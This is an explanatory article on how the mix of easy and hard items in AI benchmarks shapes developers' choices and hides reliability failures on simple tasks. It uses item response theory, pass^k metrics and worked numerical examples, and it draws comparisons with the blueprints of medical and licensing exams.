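# How the mix of easy and hard benchmark items affects what AI developers optimize

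## What benchmark difficulty is and how a score reaches a developer's choices

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become much harder over the past few years. Benchmark makers look for questions that current models get wrong, and older tests drop out of use once nearly every new model does well on them. This is reasonable if the aim is to tell the best models apart, but if few people keep score on easy questions, developers may have less reason to make sure that their models get them right every time. The question is whether this happens and, if so, how.

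Strong models have an uneven record. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests simple everyday questions. One item shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies got it wrong, according to Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*. On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the test's questions correctly, which is about as well as GPT-6 Astra did on research mathematics. When credit depended on getting every version of a question right on repeated attempts, the best score was 92.4%. That score belonged to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test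 scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The later version also does well on hard material. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models, ranks it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a demanding test of reasoning and knowledge, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Items and averages

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. To get a score, the tester runs the model on every item, marks the answers and takes the average. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write this in a way that brings difficulty into view. Put each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), call its position z, and let s(z) be the model's chance of a correct answer at that difficulty. For a benchmark of n items the score is then

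S = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n.

Every item counts the same, so whoever chooses the mix of easy and hard items also decides how much each level of difficulty counts toward the score, even if they don't think of it as weighting. The share of items at each level is the benchmark's difficulty composition. If a test has no easy items, its score won't change when a model gets better or worse at easy work alone.

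### Easy for people and easy for the model

All this assumes that an item has a difficulty, which can mean two separate things. An item is easy for people if most people answer it correctly, and easy for a particular model if that model usually answers it correctly.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models can differ in either direction. Research mathematics is now easy for some models and out of reach for nearly all people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces *ActiveVision*, a test made up of visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three human participants averaged 96% on it, while the best of six leading models in mid-2026 solved under 11%. Questions that people would all call trivial can also vary widely in difficulty for models. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense questions meant to be trivially easy for humans. All eight models tested answered ten of the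 questions correctly on every run, but no model ever answered any of three others correctly.

The evidence for each kind of easiness also differs. Showing that an item is easy for people requires testing it on people, and often nobody does. *BrainBench* has no formal human baseline, as its designers acknowledge, so its claim to be easy rests on their judgement. They are probably right about most of the questions, but the fact that a question seems obvious to its writer is weaker evidence than it looks. The results of a human test also depend on which people take it.

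A researcher can show that an item is easy for a model only by running that model on it, preferably many times, and the result holds only for that model. An item that every system failed in 2024 may be easy for current systems. Researchers who want one difficulty scale for many models usually use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues use, model j has an ability θⱼ, item i has a difficulty bᵢ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θⱼ − bᵢ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and about 95% when ability is three units higher. Sun and colleagues prefer this to a plain failure rate because it takes into account which models fail. An item that only weak models miss is easier than one that strong models also miss. The scale measures difficulty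 only for models, so most people could still fail an item at its easy end.

Mixing up these two senses leads to bad inferences. Suppose one model has never been able to count tangled loops, and another gets a sum right 97 times in 100. In ordinary talk, both are failing an easy question. The first lacks the ability, so it would be odd to say that hard benchmarks distracted its developer from preserving it. The second clearly has the ability but applies it unevenly, which is much closer to the worry about neglected easy questions.

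For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that people could solve easily without special knowledge. They also required that at least one of five models get each question wrong at least once in four tries. The second requirement excluded questions that all five models answered correctly on every try, so error rates on the exam are probably higher than on simple questions picked at random.

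### Right once and right every time

A language model normally chooses each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of answers that are correct, typically with one attempt per item. Consistency is stricter: the model has to give the correct answer every time someone asks the same easy item or an equivalent one. (A model that repeats the same wrong answer forever is not consistent in this sense.)

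Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item is correct, while pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k are. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of tool-using AI agents in settings such as retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k because pass@k did not suit that kind of work. When a model writes code and the programmer has automatic tests, several failed attempts do little harm as long as one works, but an agent helping a customer with a cancelled flight gets only one attempt.

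The measures can give very different results for the same model. If a model answers an item correctly 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts are all correct is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 1 − 0.03¹⁰, which is practically 100%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass^k has to be calculated for each item and then averaged. Raising a model's average accuracy over the whole benchmark to the tenth power is therefore the wrong way to calculate pass^10. Suppose two models both average 97% on 100 items. One has a 97% chance of answering each item correctly, so its pass^10 is about 74%. The other always answers 97 items correctly and always fails the remaining three, so its pass^10 is 97%. Any other model with the same average falls between them. The difference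 also matters to users, who can learn to avoid three known weaknesses but can do little about errors that might occur anywhere.

Testers don't know a model's true chance of getting an item right, so they estimate it from repeated runs. If a model gets c of n runs right, the estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run was correct. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With nine correct runs out of ten, the estimate of pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only one failure every group of four includes a success. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. That assumption holds for a question asked in a fresh conversation, but not for an agent that edits files if nobody restores them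 between runs.

Consistency also covers equivalent items, so Kelly and colleagues group their questions into families of four close variants and look for success across the whole family. Measuring consistency requires a more accurate answer key than measuring accuracy does. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) call a model reliable on a type of task if it always or nearly always answers correctly, provided the questions are clear and unambiguous. That proviso matters because if one answer in twenty in the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and nobody can tell from the score whether it made real mistakes.

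### How a test becomes hard

Benchmarks are usually made harder in three ways, and Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test from 2025, has gone through all of them. First, experts can write harder items. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, say they did this because models had passed 90% on popular older tests. Second, test makers can remove the items that models solve, which is called adversarial filtering. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's organisers tried every candidate question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly. Third, people can replace the whole test, usually at saturation, when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam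 among its legacy evaluations, and the firm's main index includes HLE-Diamond.

These methods raise different kinds of difficulty. Expert writing makes items harder for people and may also make them harder for models. Filtering selects only for difficulty for the chosen models, so it can keep items that people find very easy.

Hard tests are suited to finding faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to discover faults and testing to assess reliability in use. Discovering faults means testing where they are likely, while estimating how often a system will fail its users means sampling the tasks those users bring, even though that may turn up fewer new faults. A developer deciding what to fix next therefore needs a different test from a hospital deciding whether to install a chatbot,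 and a score on one test is fairly weak evidence of how the system would do on the other.

### From the score to the model

For the difficulty of benchmarks to affect how a model handles easy questions, three things have to be true:

1. The selection of items changes the score, including which models come out ahead and which improvements show up at all.
2. Developers use the score to choose training data, to choose between checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) and to decide what to release.
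3. Those choices change how the model behaves on easy inputs.

Published statements of the worry tend not to distinguish between hiding a failure and causing it. Vendrow and colleagues argue that because the field discards benchmarks once models do well enough, developers are "never encouraged" to reach proper reliability on them. Kelly and colleagues call elementary failures "a byproduct of modern evaluation design" and add that standard benchmarks hide them. But a test could hide failures that were always there, and a developer could cause new ones with a training method that public tests did not influence. Both papers count models' mistakes, which is useful, but a count cannot show what the developer was aiming at when the model acquired them.

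The direction of the effect isn't obvious, because hard problems contain easy steps. If a problem takes ten simple steps, each right 97% of the time, and any slip ruins the answer, the model solves it only about 74% of the time. A developer who cares only about hard benchmarks therefore still has a reason to get rid of the simple slips that cause failures on hard problems, though these may not include slips like misreading a neon sign.

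Each step from benchmark items to developers' choices needs its own evidence. Much of the claim that item selection changes scores follows from arithmetic, and researchers can check the rest by rescoring the same models after adding or removing items. Whether developers act on the scores has to be judged from what they do. Release announcements show which tests a company reports and when it stops reporting them, and accounts of training sometimes describe which results developers used to choose between checkpoints. These records are incomplete, because a company may run an easy test every night without ever reporting it. Schools offer a partial analogy with a longer record, because teachers have worked for decades under tests whose contents they could predict.

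The most direct evidence of the effect on model behaviour comes from controlled training experiments. A researcher trains copies of one starting model on easy, hard or mixed material, with everything else held equal, and then compares them on easy items, especially those the starting model could already solve. Tests of finished commercial models can measure how often a model fails on simple questions, but they cannot replace these experiments. A 3% failure rate is worse than a previous version's 1% but better than 10%, and even with that comparison, the rate does not show which training decision was responsible.

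## What an average score rewards under different mixes of easy and hard items

Sort a benchmark's items into levels of difficulty, and its average score becomes a weighted sum. If w₁ is the share of items at the first level and s₁ is the model's accuracy on them, and so on up to the hardest level D, then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_D s_D,

where the shares add up to 1. Training can change only the accuracies, and the shares fix how much each change adds to the score. An example with two levels is enough to show how a different mix can reverse a developer's decision.

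### Two changes to one model

Suppose a model gets 97% of easy items and 40% of hard items right, and its developer can make only one of two changes. Change A raises accuracy on easy items to 99.5% and leaves it at 40% on hard items. Change B raises accuracy on hard items to 46% but lowers it to 96% on easy items. These numbers are invented, and only training experiments can show whether real models face such a trade-off. The resulting scores are as follows.

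| Share of easy items | Before | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.6 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 45.95 | 51.0 |
| 95% | 94.15 | 96.5 | 93.5 |

A developer would pick A using the first test and B using the second. To find where the choice switches, let w be the share of easy items. A is 3.5 points ahead of B on easy items and 6 points behind on hard ones, so the two tie when 3.5w = 6(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 63%.

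The last row represents a product whose users mostly make easy requests. It fails on 6.5% of inputs with B and 3.5% with A, so B fails almost twice as often. B is also worse than the original model, which fails on 5.85%. Yet B scores higher than the original on every test with fewer than about 86% easy items. That includes the test with 80% easy items, where A scores highest but B is still a small improvement over the original, so a developer who had never thought of A might well release B.

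An average score counts every failure as equally bad, which is debatable. Someone who uses a model for research may care far more about one solved hard problem than about one mistake on a simple question. When 95% of inputs are easy, B becomes the better choice if a hard success is worth more than about 11 easy ones. That could be true for some users, but it seems unlikely for an airline's customer service desk.

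### Little to gain and much to lose

A model that gets 97% of easy items right can improve by at most three percentage points on them. If easy items make up a tenth of the test, getting them all right adds 0.3 points to the overall score, while getting all the hard items right would add 54. Accuracy on easy items can fall much further than it can rise. A drop from 97% to 87% would lower the overall score by one point if easy items were 10% of the test, and by eight points if they were 80%. So when benchmark makers remove easy items that models nearly always get right, they remove a small reward for improving and a much larger penalty for getting worse. How much that penalty matters depends on whether training tends to reduce accuracy on easy items.

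Scoring for consistency restores some of the reward for reliability on easy items. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the easy items, change A raises its pass^10 (the chance of getting an item right in all ten attempts) on them from 74% to 95%, and B lowers it to 66%. If a benchmark scored easy items by pass^10 and hard items by single attempts, A would score higher than B whenever easy items made up more than about 17% of the test, compared with 63% when all items are scored by single attempts. The gain is smaller if the failures are concentrated in a few items that the model always gets wrong.

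Small losses near the ceiling are also hard to see. Take a developer who wants to notice a fall from 97% to 96% on easy items, and who counts a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate). With n separate answers from each version of the model, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) / n],

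and twice that comes down to one percentage point when n is about 2,700. The rise from 40% to 46% on hard items needs only about 540 answers from each version. A benchmark of 1,000 items with 10% easy ones has 900 hard items, which is enough to show B's gain, and 100 easy items, on which the standard error is 2.6 points. B's loss would disappear in the noise.

Giving both versions the same items can reduce the number needed. If the old failures all persist and the only change is that one item in a hundred goes from right to wrong, about 400 items are enough. If the errors instead fall at random on each run, using the same items doesn't help, and the number needed stays near 2,700.

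Benchmark makers therefore have a sensible reason to avoid easy items. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor*, posted on the forum LessWrong, considers how to choose the difficulty of 1,000 questions. If they are all near one difficulty, the test separates models of about that ability well and other models poorly. If they are spread out, the test covers a wide range of abilities, but it has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. A maker who wants to rank this year's best models will choose questions that only some of those models get right, and these are usually much harder than the ones they all get right.

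### Measuring the mismatch

Real benchmarks have many levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues' formula for the average score treats difficulty as a scale from 0 to 1. They describe a benchmark as a measure over that scale, in which each of the n items puts a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty. They use the Wasserstein distance to compare this measure with a target, the spread of difficulty that the user of the score cares about. If the benchmark's weight were sand spread along the scale, the Wasserstein distance would be the average distance the sand has to travel to take the shape of the target.

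The distance limits how far the benchmark can mislead. Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another at difficulty z, and suppose that this lead never changes faster than some rate L along the scale. Sun and colleagues prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ L × W₁,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. If the lead on the target is larger than L × W₁, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

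Suppose the invented model places easy items at 0 and hard items at 1 on the difficulty scale, and B's lead over A rises linearly from −3.5 points to +6, so L is 9.5 points. Going from 80% easy items to 10% moves 70% of the weight across the whole scale, so W₁ is 0.7 and the limit is 6.65 points. B's average lead shifts by exactly that much, from −1.6 to +5.05. A distance of 0.10 could shift the lead by less than one point. If the gap between two models changes sharply within a narrow band of difficulty, L is larger and the guarantee is weaker, but a user who has only the two average scores can't tell whether this is the case.

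Where users have no particular purpose in mind, Sun and colleagues propose a uniform target, with equal weight everywhere on the scale. Their argument applies when one knows a model's average lead over another but not where on the scale that lead lies. Under any other target, the measured lead could be smaller than the true average if the lead happened to fall where the target gives less weight. They don't recommend the uniform target for every use. For a company that knows 95% of its customers' requests are easy, even a perfectly uniform benchmark would give the wrong weights.

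Sun and colleagues also study gaps, the stretches of the difficulty scale where a benchmark has no items. If training raises accuracy across a stretch no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the whole improvement may fall between two items, in which case no number of repeat runs will reveal it. A wider stretch must include at least one item, so enough repeat runs will show the change. Likewise, a developer could damage a model's performance in a gap without affecting the score.

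### Twenty-five benchmarks

To see how common these problems are, Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models of very different strength, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts per item. For the other four, which contain agent tasks, they used existing results from stronger commercial models. They fitted an item response model to each benchmark and compared the estimated difficulties with a uniform spread.

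Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of science questions, had the largest, at 0.178, and the ten also included the coding test HumanEval and the medical test MedQA. Eight benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. Most of these eight were small, such as the three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems each. Only HumanEval is on both lists. The counts are approximate, because the uncertainty in the largest gap (a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041) could move a couple of benchmarks across the threshold. The general finding that gaps are much wider than chance would produce still holds up well.

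The Wasserstein distance measures how far a test's mix of item difficulties is from uniform, but not whether the test leans easy or hard. A test with mostly easy items is as far from uniform as its mirror image with mostly hard ones. Ten benchmarks with a large mismatch could therefore all lean towards easy items, all lean towards hard ones, or bunch in the middle. None of this shows that benchmarks have too few easy items.

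Sun and colleagues' method also can't detect that a benchmark lacks easy items, because it rescales each benchmark's difficulties so that its own easiest item sits at 0 and its own hardest at 1. Suppose all benchmarks shared a common scale from 0 to 1, and one test's items were spread evenly over the hardest tenth of it. On that scale, the test's distance from a uniform distribution would be 0.45, and it would have a gap of 0.9 where the easier items should be. After rescaling, the distance would be practically zero and the gap would disappear.

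The published numbers fit this. The AIME is an invitational contest for students who did well on the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The 2024 AIME has a distance of 0.077 and the 2023 AMC has 0.089, so they look about equally balanced, although the AIME is meant to be much harder. MATH-500, which draws on competition problems of five graded levels, looks less balanced than either, at 0.164. The distance measures how evenly each test covers its own range of difficulty. The same 12 models were tested on all 21 benchmarks outside agent tasks, so fitting the results together could put those benchmarks on one scale. That would come closer to showing which of them leave out easy work.

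A different experiment by Sun and colleagues gives better evidence that the mix matters in practice. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks until the remaining items were spread more evenly across difficulty levels, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random raised it only to 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't change at all. So the difficulty mix can change how real models rank, but on most of these benchmarks it did so only slightly.

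### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also propose a method for filling the gaps, called BenchFill. It uses a language model to rewrite existing items near a gap, aiming for a difficulty in the middle of the gap. The 12 test models then attempt each new item to estimate its difficulty, and the next round starts from the best candidates. GPT-5.4 checks the answers, and human experts review the final choice. With three new items for each of eight benchmarks, the combined width of the three largest gaps fell by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have cut it by 35%, and rewriting without the step-by-step search cut it by 18%.

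A further experiment tested whether filling a gap makes a difference to someone watching a training run. For each of three AIME sets, a model was lightly trained to improve around one gap and scored before and after, with 32 attempts per item. On the original 30 problems, the gains were 0.1 to 1.0 points, none distinguishable from chance. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4 to 3.7 points, all statistically significant.

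One item out of 31 is worth 3.2 points, and working backwards from the averages shows that nearly all of the visible gain came from the new item. Accuracy on it rose by 72, 84 and 100 points in the three cases. This shows that a well-placed item can reveal a change that the rest of the test misses. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such concentrated changes, and a score that moves because of one question is an unreliable basis for choosing between training runs. BenchFill also adds items only between a benchmark's easiest and hardest existing items, so it would not add easy items to a hard test that lacks them.

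### Resampling by subject

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a larger experiment on test composition. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject, skill and other properties. The researchers drew 1,000-item tests from the collection in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of two well-known evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times and gave the tests to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

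The average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean across the four sampling methods. A model's typical rank differed significantly between sampling methods in slightly more than half of the comparisons. But with hundreds of repeats, even small shifts are significant, and the leaderboard's overall order stayed broadly the same. The choice of subject made a bigger difference. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that was better at science was worse at art and sports.

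These mixes differ in subject and may or may not also differ in difficulty. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking depends on what the testers put in the test. The calibration experiment on eight mathematics benchmarks is smaller but more relevant to the narrower claim about easy and hard items.

### When effort follows the measure

Economists have a standard model of how people change their work to suit a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from one duty to another. For example, if a factory pays by the piece and can't easily check quality, its workers may make more pieces of lower quality.

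The result depends on the assumption, made in the main version of the model, that the burden of work is determined only by the worker's total effort across all duties. When the employer pays more for one duty, the worker puts more effort into it, which makes each further hour of work more burdensome and reduces effort on the other duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be best, even when some of the work can be measured well. The harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it for time.

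*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brought this idea to AI, with the AI system in the place of the worker and its reward function in the place of pay. For benchmarks, the worker is the developer. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out this case in detail. A benchmark designer publishes a weight for each item, and a lab then divides its effort among activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, each of which may raise several items at once. With only an easy group of items and a hard group, the lab's best response gives

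expected performance on easy items = M_EE v_E + M_EH v_H.

Here v_E and v_H are the weights on the easy and hard groups. M_EE measures how much performance on the easy group improves from work prompted by v_E, and M_EH measures how much it improves from work prompted by v_H.

If the designer shifts a little weight from easy to hard items, easy performance changes in proportion to M_EH − M_EE. It falls unless work aimed at hard items helps easy ones at least as much as work aimed at easy items does. If M_EH is zero, a lab that faces only hard items leaves its easy performance unchanged. Easy performance drops below its starting level only if M_EH is negative, meaning that work that improves hard items makes easy ones worse. The algebra allows either sign, so we can look at experiments with reinforcement learning on hard problems to find out which one holds in practice.

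Haupt and colleagues also ask which weights would be best for society, and their answer gives some support to dropping easy items. For a single item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is now the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in its score and r is the lab's dislike of risk. An item that hardly improves with effort should get little weight even if it matters a great deal, and items near the ceiling are often like that. But the formula gives credit for progress from a starting point, and it has no separate term for the harm of losing what a model can already do. When Haupt and colleagues estimated improvability for real items, they left out those with a chance of a correct answer above 95% or below 5%, and also those that got worse with more training. Those exclusions, 16.4% of items in all, take out most of what one would need to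 study neglect or damage at the easy end.

The multitask result doesn't hold for every pair of tasks. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual distinction, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more difficult, and complements if it makes it less difficult. Limited staff time and computing power tend to make easy and hard items substitutes. But hard problems contain easy steps, so some improvements help with both.

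The model also assumes that the lab wants only a high score. A company that sells access to its AI models loses customers when they get simple things wrong, so it has some reason to care about easy inputs whatever the public benchmarks contain. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can use restrictions instead of rewards when performance is hard to measure. A developer could similarly refuse to release any version that does worse on easy items than the last one. That rule would block change B under any mix of items, as long as the developer keeps enough easy items to detect a one-point fall.

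Their other remedy is to give the duties that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A lab can do this with its staff by setting up a separate team for reliability. This is harder to do with the model, because both teams are changing the same parameters, and one team's training run can undo the other's work.

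## How educational and professional tests set their difficulty mix

People who write exams for doctors, architects or schoolchildren also have to decide how many easy and hard questions to ask, and they have developed methods for doing so. Their central document is the test blueprint, a written plan that sets how many items a test has for each content area and, ideally, for each level of difficulty. The main American guide to making one is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes with two other professional bodies, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Under Standard 4.2, which Doğan (2016) quotes in *Test Design and Development*, test makers should define a test's content, length, item formats and desired psychometric properties, meaning measurable features such as how hard the items are. Test makers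 can choose their own difficulty mix, but they have to choose one and write it down.

### From purpose to finished test

Designing a test starts with a statement of purpose. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, give the example of the Architect Registration Examination, which assesses the parts of practice that bear on health, safety and welfare. That purpose rules out a question about the history of ornament, for example, even though such a question might separate excellent architects from average ones very well.

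Next, the makers decide what to cover. A school test takes its topics from the curriculum, and a licensing test takes them from a practice analysis, which is a study of what people in the job do. Often, experts list the tasks and a representative sample of practitioners rates each one, for example by importance or frequency. Margolis and colleagues advise asking directly about whichever of these will decide the content. Importance and frequency can differ a lot, since most doctors rarely treat a severe allergic reaction but have to get it right when they do. Test makers use the survey as a guide and don't follow it strictly, because some skills don't fit the format of an exam. They should repeat the survey about every seven to ten years.

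A task can be rated frequent and important even if almost every practitioner performs it correctly, because neither rating measures difficulty. Those ratings are grounds for testing the task, so easy material can get into a licensing exam. Easy questions have no similar way into a benchmark whose makers simply look for questions that models fail.

The makers then turn their decisions into percentages. Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) covers the basic sciences. Its public blueprint, given in USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, allots 12–16% of the questions to the reproductive and endocrine systems, 7–11% to the cardiovascular system, and 4–6% to biostatistics, epidemiology and population health. The same questions must also fit a set of percentage ranges for the competencies they assess.

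| Competency | Share of Step 1 questions |
|---|---|
| Applying foundational science concepts | 60–70% |
| Diagnosis | 20–25% |
| Communication and interpersonal skills | 6–9% |
| Practice-based learning and improvement | 4–6% |

Disciplines also have ranges, from pathology (45–55%) to genetics (5–10%). Even the lower ends add up to 135%, so many questions must count under more than one discipline.

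None of these ranges refers to difficulty. USMLE may well have internal difficulty targets, but students can learn from the blueprint only what the exam covers, not how hard it will be. Specifications for educational tests often list cognitive levels too, as Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe. These levels are a poor guide to difficulty, because a recall question can be much harder than a reasoning question.

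Test makers usually set difficulty in a separate document from the content plan. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025) write in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments* that, conventionally, one team writes the content specifications and another writes the psychometric ones, with little contact between them. Doğan, then a resident expert at the US National Center for Education Statistics, lists the options for target difficulty. Test makers can spread items roughly evenly over the scale, centre them on the students' level, place them above or below it, or cluster them around chosen points. Doğan also recommends that between 5% and 95% of students should answer each item correctly. Under that rule, test makers would drop an item that 97% of students get right. Educational testing therefore has its own bias against very easy items, which stay in mostly because the content plan calls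 for them.

Test makers try each item out on people before it counts toward a score. An earlier edition of the Standards required these people to be as representative as possible of those the test was for, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). Adversarial filtering, by contrast, tries items out on a few leading models. Tryouts also expose faulty items. If weak students get an item right about as often as strong ones, its wording may be ambiguous or its answer key wrong.

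Finally, the makers assemble a test form from items that together meet the content percentages and the difficulty plan. Successive forms often share some items, called anchors, which let the makers put all the scores on one scale. When an AI benchmark replaces an older one outright, the two share no anchors, and the new score won't show whether a model has got worse at the old material.

### How much an item reveals

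The statistical case against easy items comes from item response theory. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives the chance of a correct answer as P = σ(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. Difficulties usually lie between −3 and +3 when ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, according to NCME's *Dichotomous IRT Models* (2025).

An answer reveals most about ability where the chance of success rises most steeply with ability. Psychometricians measure this with item information, which in the one-parameter model is

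I = P(1 − P).

It is highest when the outcome is most uncertain and close to zero when the tester could have predicted the answer.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A test's information is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. A hundred items that a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.2 on the ability scale, while a hundred at 97% give about 0.59. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. The item's information is then a²P(1 − P), so an easy item can give as much information as a harder one,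 but an item at 97% needs about three times the discrimination of an item at 50% to do so.

Frederic Lord, who did much of the founding work on these models, reached a related conclusion about whole tests in 1952. He calculated that a multiple-choice test is most reliable when its items are all about equally difficult, with the share of correct answers somewhat above the midpoint between pure guessing and a perfect score. With four options per question, that midpoint is 62.5%.

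In educational and professional testing, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. The term can mislead people who come to it from AI, because it describes the test rather than how consistently test-takers answer correctly. If every candidate answers every item correctly every time, there are no differences to find, and the test is useless by this standard.

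### Ranking people and certifying them

Whether low-information items belong on a test depends on what the test is for. Huff and colleagues write that most educational tests used to be mainly for ranking people, for example to choose college applicants, the top 2% for a gifted programme or the bottom 20% for special services. Most items on a ranking test should be ones that about half of the people it has to separate would answer correctly, so a test needs easy items to find the bottom 20% and hard items to find the top 2%. A leaderboard of the best AI models resembles the search for the top 2%, so a hard benchmark is psychometrically sound for that purpose.

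A licensing exam has to separate people who meet a minimum standard from people who don't. Margolis and colleagues point out that its scores are not designed to distinguish among candidates who pass. The exam needs precision around the pass mark but can be less precise elsewhere. If the pass mark is at ability 0, the makers want plenty of items with a difficulty near 0, even if most candidates are well above that. A candidate at +2 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, so a well-trained group will find the exam fairly easy, which is acceptable for licensing. Huff and colleagues recommend a similar approach for school tests that sort students into performance levels. They argue that makers should write tasks for each level from the start, so that the test has enough information at every boundary, instead of hoping that the finished items will provide it.

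The pass mark also has to reflect the harm each kind of error does. Passing an incompetent doctor can kill patients, while failing a competent one damages a career and leaves the public with fewer doctors. Margolis and colleagues advise each programme to decide how much of each error it will tolerate, since no one can tell from exam results which borderline candidates were wrongly passed or failed.

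Many boards set the pass mark with the Angoff method. At the American Board of Radiology (ABR), a panel of certified specialists first describes a candidate who would only just pass. According to ABR's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*, the panel often describes someone who practises safely and does well with typical cases but may struggle with unusual ones. The panel then judges how difficult the questions are, and those judgements determine the pass mark.

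Suppose a panel expects a candidate who just deserves to pass to answer 90% of 60 routine questions and 40% of 40 questions about rare cases correctly. The pass mark is then 54 + 16 = 70 out of 100. But someone could also reach 70 by getting 45 routine questions and 25 rare ones right, despite missing a quarter of the routine questions. So a pass mark on the total score is only a weak guarantee of competence at routine work, even when most of the items test it.

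Examiners tend to favour stricter rules, according to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for Standard Setting*. These rules require a candidate to reach the overall pass mark and also meet extra conditions, such as passing a minimum number of stations (separate tasks within the exam) or never receiving a clear fail. The Academy warns about the measurement error in single items and stations. If a rule allowed no misses on ten essential items, a candidate who gets each one right 99% of the time would still fail in nearly 10% of sittings.

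### Strong test-takers who miss easy items

An ability estimate depends little on which items a test-taker misses. In the one-parameter model, two people who take the same items and get the same number right receive the same estimate, even if one missed the three hardest items and the other missed the three easiest. In the two-parameter model, the estimate depends on the discriminations of the items each person got right, but the difficulties of those items still make no difference.

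Person-fit statistics detect the difference. A common one takes each answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), subtracts the model's predicted chance of a right answer (P), squares the result, divides it by P(1 − P) and averages over the test. The average should be near 1. Missing an item with a 50% chance of a right answer adds 1 to the sum, while missing one with a 97% chance adds about 32. On a test with 50 items at each of these levels, the model predicts one or two misses among the easy items, and a test-taker who misses five of them has an average of about 2.1.

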